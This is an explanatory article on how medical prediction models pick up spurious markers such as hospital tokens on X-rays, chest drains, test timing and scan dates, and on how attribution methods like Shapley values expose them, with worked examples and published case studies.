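# Removing Markers That Clinicians Judge Irrelevant from Medical Prediction Models

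## What makes a medical marker spurious, and why do models rely on it?

A medical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as dying from pneumonia or developing cancer within five years. These facts are called markers, features or predictors. A marker may be a laboratory value, a vital sign, a diagnosis code in the record or a measured property of an image. An algorithm usually sets how much each marker counts by finding the weights that best reproduce the known outcomes of past patients. Doctors who look at the resulting model sometimes judge that a heavily weighted marker has nothing to do with the disease. One response is to let clinicians review the most influential markers, delete those they reject and train the model again. Whether that helps depends on how those markers came to be in the model.

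### What training and testing reward

Logistic regression, a standard method in medical research, shows the mechanism most plainly. The model multiplies each marker x by a weight b, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The algorithm adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known outcomes (1 for patients who died, 0 for those who lived) as closely as possible. The basic version keeps changing a marker's weight while the errors (outcome minus p) still rise or fall with that marker, and it stops when, for every marker, the errors multiplied by the marker's value add up to zero across the training patients. The calculation uses nothing else, so a cause of the disease, an effect of it and a clerical habit that happens to go with sicker patients all get weight in the same way. Neural networks and other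 flexible methods follow the same principle but can pick up weaker and more complex associations.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) illustrates which markers can end up in a model. The study had 196 variables on pneumonia patients from five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Its logistic regression included age and sex by design and selected the other variables by statistical significance, for a total of 102. These included blood pressure and kidney function, but also marital status and which of two oxygen tests the staff had done first. The order of the tests is a proxy, a marker that carries information about something else, in this case perhaps how ill the patient looked on arrival. The order itself presumably doesn't harm the lungs.

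Developers test a model on patients they held back from training. Cooper and colleagues trained on 1,601 patients and tested on 686. They scored each model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression scored 0.774. This is an internal test, on patients from the same source as the training data, and it can reveal patterns that arose in that data by chance. Detecting patterns that hold at these hospitals but not at others requires an external test, on patients from another place or period, because the patients in an internal test passed through the same wards and machines as the training patients.

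### A model that reads only the machine

A hypothetical model is trained to predict a disease from 2,000 chest scans. Half come from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move, and 40% of those patients have the disease. The other half come from fixed machines in the radiology department, and 10% of those patients have it. If the model uses only the type of machine, it will assign a risk of 40% to every portable scan and 10% to every fixed one.

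This model performs respectably in the setting where it was trained, even though it uses no information about anyone's lungs. Its predicted risks exactly match the average rate of illness among patients scanned on each type of machine. Of the 500 ill patients, 80% had a portable scan, compared with 40% of the 1,500 healthy patients. If we pick one ill and one healthy patient at random, the ill patient gets the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

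A new hospital then adopts the model and uses portable machines for every patient, 10% of whom are ill. The model gives them all a risk of 40%, four times the true rate. Because all the scores tie, the AUC is 0.5.

Real models combine such markers with signs of disease, which can make the fault harder to see. Suppose the model also detects a cloudy patch that is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, whichever machine is used. For a portable scan, the odds of disease in the training data are 2 to 3, and the patch raises them to 2 to 1, a risk of 67%. At the new hospital, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the patch should raise them to 1 to 3, a risk of 25%. Relying on the machine marker multiplies every patient's odds there by six, so the patients' order and the AUC are the same as with the patch alone. A developer who checked only the AUC would therefore not detect the problem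 with the machine marker.

The machine type is a spurious marker because its association with the outcome comes only from how people collected the data or gave care, and may not hold elsewhere. Shortcut learning is when a model relies on such markers instead of signs of the disease. The move to the new hospital is a distribution shift, which means that the patients, the measurements or the relationship between markers and outcome differ between training and use. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, trace shifts to changes in the population, in how institutions observe and treat it, and in definitions, as when experts revised the criteria for sepsis. They warn that the data alone may not be enough to identify a shift's origin. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Reweighting the training data,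 a standard correction, barely helps because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be recalibrated instead.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical case concerns asthma, a marker that no doctor would call irrelevant. In the 1990s a group based in Pittsburgh wanted to cut the cost of pneumonia care by predicting which patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data, which covered 14,199 adults treated as inpatients at 78 American hospitals. Clinical experts had chosen the 46 variables, including asthma, because of a known or suspected link with mortality. The group trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

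One of the methods produced plain if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, this method produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who had worked on the project, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team took this rule to the doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably genuine. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals admit them at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

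The model was meant to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. A patient with asthma who was sent home because the model predicted low risk would lose the care that had made the risk low. The rule learner's developers, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), had seen the general problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, they pointed out that their data held only inpatients, so "low risk" meant low risk in hospital, and that using the model to choose home treatment assumed such patients would do no worse at home. The 2005 study included outpatients but still needed a similar assumption. Its neural network would have assigned 394 test patients to home treatment, but 132 of them had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how those 132 would have fared at home.

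Test scores did not reveal the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma had received the same fast care. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 14,199 patients with a type of model whose terms can each be inspected as a graph. The model with the highest AUC of those they compared (0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression) again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and the researchers suspect the same cause. The association is therefore solid, but the explanation, though plausible, rests on the doctors' judgement because the 46 variables do not include how soon a patient sought help or whether the hospital used intensive care.

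The original team chose logistic regression over the more accurate neural network for use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by dropping the variable and retraining, but they worried that the network might have learned other patterns they hadn't noticed, such as a similar one for pregnant women. Caruana also notes that the asthma pattern is valid for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care would benefit from using it.

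### A causal account of shortcuts

In *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) define shortcut features in a way that depends on how the model will be used. They draw arrows from causes to effects and trace the paths that connect each marker to the outcome. In their example, a developer uses chest X-rays from four hospitals to train a model to detect COVID-19. Some of these hospitals see more COVID-19 than others, and their X-rays carry different watermarks. A fifth hospital, whose X-rays have no watermark, then uses the model.

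```
Training:       COVID-19 → lung opacity
                COVID-19 → admitting hospital → watermark

Fifth hospital: COVID-19 → lung opacity
                (no watermark)
```

Lung opacity is a sound marker because every route between it and the disease stays the same when the model moves to a new setting. The watermark is a shortcut because at least one of its routes to the disease changes. The number of ribs has no route to the disease, so a model trained on enough data learns to ignore it.

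Shortcuts can also come from confounding, where a third factor influences both the marker and the outcome, so that they move together although neither affects the other. Confounding creates a shortcut if the third factor stops acting on one of them in the new setting. A shortcut can also arise when the marker affects the outcome only in the training hospitals. Asthma is close to this last case, but it affects survival in two ways. It leads to prompt treatment, which improves survival, but this effect disappears if hospitals use the model to keep patients at home. Asthma also damages breathing, which raises the risk of death, and this effect remains. The learned weight is the sum of the two effects, so asthma is both a shortcut and a true risk factor.

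Bellamy and colleagues call their scheme informal because they do not define how closely a route must match to count as the same. They also hold that only causal knowledge can separate shortcuts from sound markers, since both predict well in the training data. That seems right for data pooled without regard to source. When the records show which hospital each patient came from, developers can see which associations change between hospitals, and some training methods use this information. But Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) point out in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* that the relevant shifts must already be present in the training data, so a developer with records from a single hospital needs someone who knows how those records were produced.

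### Why a clinician may reject a marker

Clinicians have some of that knowledge. A clinician who calls a marker clinically irrelevant means that it has no sound medical bearing on the outcome. That judgment can be mistaken, and even when it is correct, the label may cover markers with different faults.

The most obvious kind of spurious marker is a trace of the site or device, such as a watermark. There is a strong case for removing these traces if other hospitals will use the model, and Bellamy and colleagues would crop out watermarks before training. However, cropping can't remove the invisible signatures left by scanners from different manufacturers.

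Care-process markers, such as test orders, are harder to judge. A test order often reflects a doctor's impression of how ill the patient is, and it predicts well as long as doctors keep ordering tests the same way. The developer has to ask whether the model will run before the doctor decides to order the test, or will change that decision. For asthma, it may be better to keep the marker and correct its weight.

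A model must not use information from after the moment of prediction, however much it improves accuracy. Using it is called target leakage, as is using markers that partly define the outcome. Cooper and colleagues excluded length of stay and hospital costs as inputs for this reason, though they trained the network to predict them. A less obvious leak can occur when a model of five-year cancer risk is trained on a dataset that closes in 2026. A scan from 2024 can count as a case if cancer appears by 2026, but it can never count as a confirmed non-case, because five years have not passed. A model that recognises recent scans by how images from newer machines look can therefore score well by assigning them a high risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, produced this effect in simulations and found it in a real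 mammography cohort. They argue that balancing the machines between ill and healthy patients is not enough, and that the most direct remedy is to allow at least five years of follow-up after the latest scan.

Whether a model should include a demographic marker can depend on the marker's causal relationships. A high body mass index can thicken the heart's main pumping chamber, and it alters the electrocardiogram from which a model might detect the thickening. Blaas and colleagues simulated a patient characteristic of this kind. In one scenario, 40% of the training patients had the characteristic. A model that left it out did worse than guessing once more than 80% of new patients had it, while a model that included it maintained its performance. In another scenario, leaving it out made almost no difference. When the characteristic's link to the disease was spurious, including it could be more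 harmful than ignoring it.

Faults in the data can also make a marker misleading. The 78-hospital database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of the patients had a heart rate of zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, was associated with low risk. They inferred that doctors do not order the test for patients who seem healthy, but a normal result would also be recorded as zero. A clinician who rejected heart rate after seeing a graph of such data would be right to distrust the recorded values but wrong to conclude that heart rate is irrelevant, so the solution is to fix the coding.

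Finally, the marker may be useful in a way that the clinician has not recognised. The logistic regression of 2005 kept the route used to take the patient's temperature. The route is not a symptom of pneumonia, but armpit readings run lower than rectal ones, so knowing the route can make the temperature reading more informative. Statisticians call a marker a suppressor if it is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another marker. The route may also be a proxy, if staff choose it according to how ill the patient is. Even a familiar marker can behave unexpectedly. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues think this jump may be real and tentatively link it to retirement and changes in health insurance. The risk jumps again at about 86, where the estimates are less certain, and they propose training on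 another sample to see whether that jump persists.

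## Which spurious markers have been found in medical models?

Most of the well-documented cases come from chest X-rays. Several institutions have published large collections of these images, so researchers can train a model on one hospital's X-rays and test it on another's. Health records and laboratory data have produced cases too. In health records especially, it is harder to tell a spurious marker from a useful one.

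### Hospital and scanner traces in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of network for images, to find pneumonia. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

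A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading, because the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when the researchers scored the hospitals separately. The pooled score can be higher than both because it also compares ill patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai, so nearly three-quarters of the comparisons were between an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A model can get all of those right by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

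Another network correctly identified the source hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the small metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side, which differ between hospitals. But cropping out the tokens would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that the network was also detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

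To test whether the pneumonia networks used these traces, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied across the sets.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
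| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well in both places. The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The original network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone (0.725 and 0.756), so pooling the data doesn't seem to have made the model worse at a new hospital, though it did make the internal score a poor guide to how the model would do there.

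A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

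Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals may reflect labelling rather than disease. The program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted a case whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A network that recognises Mount Sinai's images may therefore be predicting, in part, this looser labelling.

### COVID-19 models trained on mismatched collections

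Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed the kind of dataset that many of these groups had used. Its 408 positive X-rays came from journal articles and websites, while its 112,120 negative ones all came from NIH, so any difference between the two sources, even an arrow drawn on an image for publication, separated patients with COVID-19 from patients without it. They also built a second dataset from X-rays taken in the Valencia region of Spain. They expected it to be cleaner, but its positive and negative images still came from separate collections.

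DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On images from the other dataset, the AUC was 0.70 or 0.76, depending on which dataset was used for training. All ten network designs that the team tried were less accurate on the other dataset, including some that other groups had built specifically for COVID-19.

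The gap might instead have arisen because the positive X-rays in the first dataset showed the disease more clearly than ordinary ones do, since journals tend to publish striking images. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

The researchers then looked for the markers responsible. Saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the arrows and the edges of the image. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers checked them by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a negative and a positive X-ray, the negative X-ray's predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only about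 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The positive X-ray's prediction fell only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so the network was not relying on the marker alone. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the prediction, though it stayed below 1%.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may be partly due to shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at both familiar and new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a model that uses it will pass an external test.

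Later work has looked for traces of this kind before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that nobody has built a detector for.

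*RoentMod* tested more recent chest X-ray models, including foundation models, which developers train on large collections and then adapt to many tasks. It used a program that adds realistic signs of disease to a normal X-ray. Adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. One likely reason is that certain diseases often occur together in the training data, so signs of one become a shortcut to another. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia even to a radiologist. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in a foundation model can spread to every task for which developers adapt the model.

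### Chest drains and skin ink

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax were therefore taken after doctors had diagnosed the condition and inserted a drain, which may be easier to spot than the air.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, tested how much chest drains affect a network's ability to detect a pneumothorax. The public datasets did not record which patients had drains, so two data science students taught themselves to recognise drains and labelled them in images from CheXpert, a large public collection. The researchers trained networks on up to 24,000 other CheXpert images and tested them on 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without, varying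 only how many of the pneumothorax patients had a drain.

The AUC was 0.81 when half of them had a drain, 0.85 when all of them did and 0.77 when none did. On images from NIH, the corresponding figures were 0.74, 0.81 and 0.66. The researchers also cite an earlier study, by a group that included the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner, in which a model trained and tested on NIH images had an AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.

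These comparisons can't fully isolate the effect of the drain, because patients who need one may differ in other ways, such as the size of the air pocket. The networks also did much better than guessing on patients without drains, so they had learned something besides the drain. Still, the result matters because a diagnostic model is meant for patients without drains. Zech and colleagues had already raised the concern that, in an emergency department, such a model could miss a pneumothorax because nobody has treated it yet.

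Unlike a model that relies on hospital tokens, one that relies on drains can score well in external tests, because doctors everywhere insert drains for the same reason. Researchers found the fault by looking at the images and scoring the model separately on treated and untreated patients.

A similar case comes from dermatology, where surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. DeGrave describes a study of a skin-cancer model approved for the European market. Researchers compared the model's output for the same skin before and after they applied the ink, and found that the output depended partly on the ink.

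### Knee X-rays, beer and the date of the image

In the cases so far, the networks were trained to detect something that X-rays or photographs of skin can show. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose a task that should be impossible, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

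Models predicted from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate beans, although knees show no sign of diet. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the hospital system where the researchers work, attributes the results to markers such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. Diets vary by region, so signs of the clinic can help a model predict whether a patient eats beans. The researchers had little success removing such markers. Hill said that if a network was kept from learning one marker, it would learn another that it had previously ignored.

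An AUC of 0.63 is only modestly better than guessing and too low for diagnosis. But if the outcome had been plausible, such as early diabetes, a researcher might well have announced that knee X-rays contain a new sign of the disease, since other networks can detect traits in images that doctors can't see there, including a patient's race. The fault was easy to notice with beans and beer because everyone could tell that the result was absurd.

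Hill's networks could predict, among other things, the year an X-ray was taken. Xu and colleagues tested whether a network could do the same with 25,511 mammograms taken between 2013 and 2020. Given only the images, it predicted the year with an AUC of 0.83.

The year of a mammogram helps a model predict five-year cancer risk because recent patients can already count as cases but can't yet count as cancer-free for five years. For example, suppose a hospital takes 1,000 mammograms at the end of 2014 and another 1,000 at the end of 2018, and every woman has a 1% chance of developing cancer each year. The records close at the end of 2020, and the developer tests the model on women whose five-year outcome is known.

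Of the women scanned in 2014, about 50 developed cancer within five years, and follow-up confirmed that the other 950 did not. Of the women scanned in 2018, about 20 have developed cancer. The other 980 are excluded from the test because they have had only two years of follow-up. That leaves 70 women with cancer, 20 of them from 2018, and 950 without it, all from 2014. A model that gives newer scans a higher risk ranks those 20 above every woman without cancer and ties the other 50 with them. Its AUC is 20/70 + ½ × 50/70, or about 0.64, even though the women scanned in 2018 were at no greater risk.

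Statisticians call this cutoff administrative censoring, meaning that the outcome is unknown because the study ended, not because of anything about the patient. Uneven record-keeping can make the bias worse. A cancer is recorded as soon as doctors find it, but a woman counts as cancer-free only up to her most recent check, and women with recent scans have had fewer chances to return.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect directly in their mammography cohort. Their first set of outcomes stopped in August 2020, the month of the last scans, so 86% of the mammograms had less than five years of possible follow-up. Ranking the scans by date alone gave a five-year AUC of 0.96. A network trained on the images, without the dates, reached 0.86. The researchers then extended the follow-up to August 2025 and trained the same type of network on the same images. The AUC fell to 0.55 for the date alone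 and to 0.68 for the network.

In the first version, the network's AUC rose from 0.71 at two years to 0.86 at five, although predictions usually get harder further ahead. This odd pattern could have served as a warning that the scores were inflated. With the longer follow-up, the AUC was about 0.68 at every horizon. In simulations, the researchers also tried a standard statistical correction, which gives extra weight to patients with known outcomes to make up for similar patients who dropped out. It only reduced the five-year AUC from 0.73 to 0.70 when the true value was 0.5, because the recent scans had no healthy five-year outcomes to weight.

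### Test orders and bills in health records

A hospital record shows both the patient's condition and what the staff did. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, set out to measure how much each contributes to predictions. They studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For each test, they compared models that predicted whether the patient would be alive about three years later. All the models included age, sex and race. Some added the test result, while others added only the test's timing, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

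The researchers could examine 210 tests in consecutive pairs, and 174 of these tests improved predictions in some way. For 118 of the 174, the timing of the tests predicted survival better than the results did.

The timing of a white blood cell count, a common test for infection, is associated with survival. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors don't usually order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Many of the patients tested at 4 am were already in hospital, but this explained only part of the difference. Survival also varied with the interval between tests. It was 78.9% when a normal count came less than a day after another count, and above 95% when an abnormal count came at least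 a year after the previous one.

Even knowing that a doctor had ordered a test helped predict whether the patient would die. For 211 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test were significantly more likely to die than patients who didn't, and for 22 others they were less likely to. Those 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues argue against treating markers such as "hour of blood test" as noise, although a clinician who saw the hour near the top of a list of markers might reject it at once because it has no effect on the patient. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model that combined timing and results predicted better than a model with either alone. But if a hospital started drawing all its routine blood samples at 4 am, the hour would immediately lose most of its predictive value there. The study also looked at one kind of test at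 a time, so it doesn't show that timing would predict better than a full set of results in a model that had both.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could perform with information on almost nothing but the actions of staff. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using basic facts about the patient and provider and the itemised charges from the first day. For a patient with a heart attack, the charges might list two troponin tests (which detect damage to the heart), an electrocardiogram and a dose of heparin. The charges don't include test results, vital signs or doctors' notes.

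The researchers compared their networks with published models that used the full records of 216,221 patients.

| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The networks came this close even though they had only minutes of charges for a patient admitted just before midnight, while the published models had a full 24 hours of data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with scores like these may only be "looking over" the clinician's shoulder. In their example, a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor stops worrying, but the model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered.

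The comparison is limited because the two sets of models used different patients and hospitals, and the charges-based networks also received patient demographics and provider details, which accounted for much of their accuracy. The full-record models may not have relied on staff actions, even though another model could do nearly as well using them. The study does provide a baseline. If a developer claims that a model has found something in the patient's physiology that doctors have missed, the model should at least outperform one given only a record of what the doctors did.

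Some recent studies make this kind of comparison within their own data. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 blood measurements, though patients rarely have all of them at once. A separate model fills in the missing values, but the predictor's input still contains some information about which values were missing. The researchers therefore ran control analyses to measure how much this information contributed to the predictions.

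### Microbes that were not in the tumours

Spurious markers can also arise after the data leave the hospital. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) reported that traces of microbes could distinguish one cancer from another. They took genetic sequences from more than 10,000 patients with 33 types of cancer, set aside those that matched the human genome and matched the rest to known microbes. They then trained models on the microbe counts, and many of the models were almost perfect.

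Some of the microbes the models relied on made little biological sense as cancer markers. A leading marker for adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, was Hepandensovirus, a genus of viruses that infect shrimp. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reexamined the underlying data to find where such markers came from in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*.

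They found that most of the sequences counted as bacterial were human. The original team had compared them with a database in which some of the supposedly bacterial genomes contained stretches of human DNA. The team had made a separate error when adjusting the counts to remove differences between laboratories. The adjustment gave each type of cancer its own distinctive values, and the models used these to tell cancers apart. For example, the raw count of the shrimp virus in the adrenal tumours was zero, but the adjustment turned those zeros into a number that set the tumours apart from other cancers.

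Testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because their data had gone through the same adjustment. An expert reading the list of top markers was more likely to notice it, and would have been right to reject the shrimp virus. But deleting the virus and retraining would not have repaired the model, because the adjustment had left the same kind of label in the values of other microbes.

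The original team defended its findings with a new analysis in 2024, but in June of that year *Nature* retracted the 2020 article. By then, Gihawi and colleagues had identified more than a dozen other published studies that used the same data.

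## How do developers find the markers that drive a model?

An expert could object to the shrimp virus only because it appeared on a list of the markers that the cancer models relied on most. To make such a list, developers give every marker an attribution score, which measures how much the marker changes the model's output, either for one patient or on average. The raw weights of a logistic regression are unreliable as attribution scores because their size depends on the markers' units (the weight for height is 100 times as large in metres as in centimetres). More flexible models have no single weight for each marker.

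### Shapley values

One popular score comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributes. In a prediction model, the players are the markers, and the winnings are the gap between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, write the value of marker j as a sum over every set S of the other markers, including the empty set:

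φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of markers, |S| is the number of markers in the set S, and v(S) is the expected risk when we know only the markers in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the markers in S come before marker j if we learn the markers in random order. The second is the change in expected risk when we learn j after the markers in S. The Shapley value of j is therefore the average change in expected risk from learning j, over all possible orders of the markers.

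The hypothetical chest-scan model uses only two markers, the type of machine and a cloudy patch, so we can work it out by hand. Suppose that 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients have the patch, whichever machine is used. A patient's expected risk is 25% before we know either marker. It rises to 40% if we know only that the scan was portable, to 50% if we know only that the patch is present, and to 66.7% if we know both.

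If we learn the machine before the patch, the machine adds 15 percentage points and the patch adds 26.7. If we learn the patch before the machine, the patch adds 25 points and the machine adds 16.7. The machine's Shapley value for this patient is the average of 15 and 16.7, or 15.8 points, and the patch's is 25.8. Together they account for the whole rise from 25% to 66.7%. The same calculation for all 2,000 patients gives:

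| Machine | Patch | Patients | Predicted risk | Value for machine | Value for patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Yes | 360 | 66.7% | +15.8 | +25.8 |
| Portable | No | 640 | 25.0% | +12.9 | −12.9 |
| Fixed | Yes | 240 | 25.0% | −20.0 | +20.0 |
| Fixed | No | 760 | 5.3% | −12.0 | −7.7 |

To rank the markers, developers usually drop the plus and minus signs from these values and average them over patients, as Luo, Li and Cao (2026) do in *GRASP*, a study of how to select markers for predicting death. Here the patch scores 14.1 and the machine 13.9. This list would show a clinician that the type of machine influences the model about as much as the sign of disease does. It would not show the direction of the influence, or that the two markers cancel out in 880 of the patients.

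With 30 markers, the formula requires more than 500 million sets for each marker, so developers use approximations. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Versions of SHAP differ in how they handle the markers treated as unknown. Some average over patients who share the known values, as in the example. Others fill in values from randomly chosen patients, which can produce combinations that never occur in real patients. Different versions can therefore rank the same model's markers differently.

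### Permutation importance and GSInquire

Permutation importance measures how much the finished model's accuracy depends on a marker. To calculate it, a developer shuffles the marker's values among the test patients, so that each patient gets someone else's value, and measures how much worse the model performs. SHAP values measure how far a marker moves the model's predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

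GSInquire is a less common method, designed for neural networks. According to *SolderNet* (2022), it examines how a network's units respond to an input and uses these responses to identify the parts of the input that most affected the decision. *SolderNet* applies it to photographs of soldered joints. In *COVID-Net Biochem*, Aboutalebi, Pavlova and colleagues (2022) used it to give each clinical marker an influence value for a clinician to review. They note that their procedure would work with any attribution method.

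The main evidence for GSInquire comes from a group that includes its developers. In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) removed the regions that each method marked as critical from 410 everyday photographs. They counted a removal as a success if the network changed its decision or lost at least half its confidence. GSInquire succeeded on 76% of the photographs, compared with 44% for SHAP and 38% for LIME, which approximates the model around a single prediction with a simple linear model. When only a changed decision counted, GSInquire's score fell to 51%, just ahead of the 48% for a method called Expected Gradients. The test provides little evidence about how the methods perform on laboratory values, and it can't show whether a critical region has anything to do with the true answer.

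### Correlated markers share or swap credit

Suppose the chest-scan model also receives a code for the room where the scan took place, and the code always matches the type of machine. The room adds no information, so the predictions stay the same. But whichever of the two we learn first now gets all the credit for the information they share, so the machine's average score falls from 13.9 to 7.1, and the room also scores 7.1. The patch's score stays near 14. The spurious information influences the model as much as before, but a clinician who reviewed only markers with a score above 10 would now miss it.

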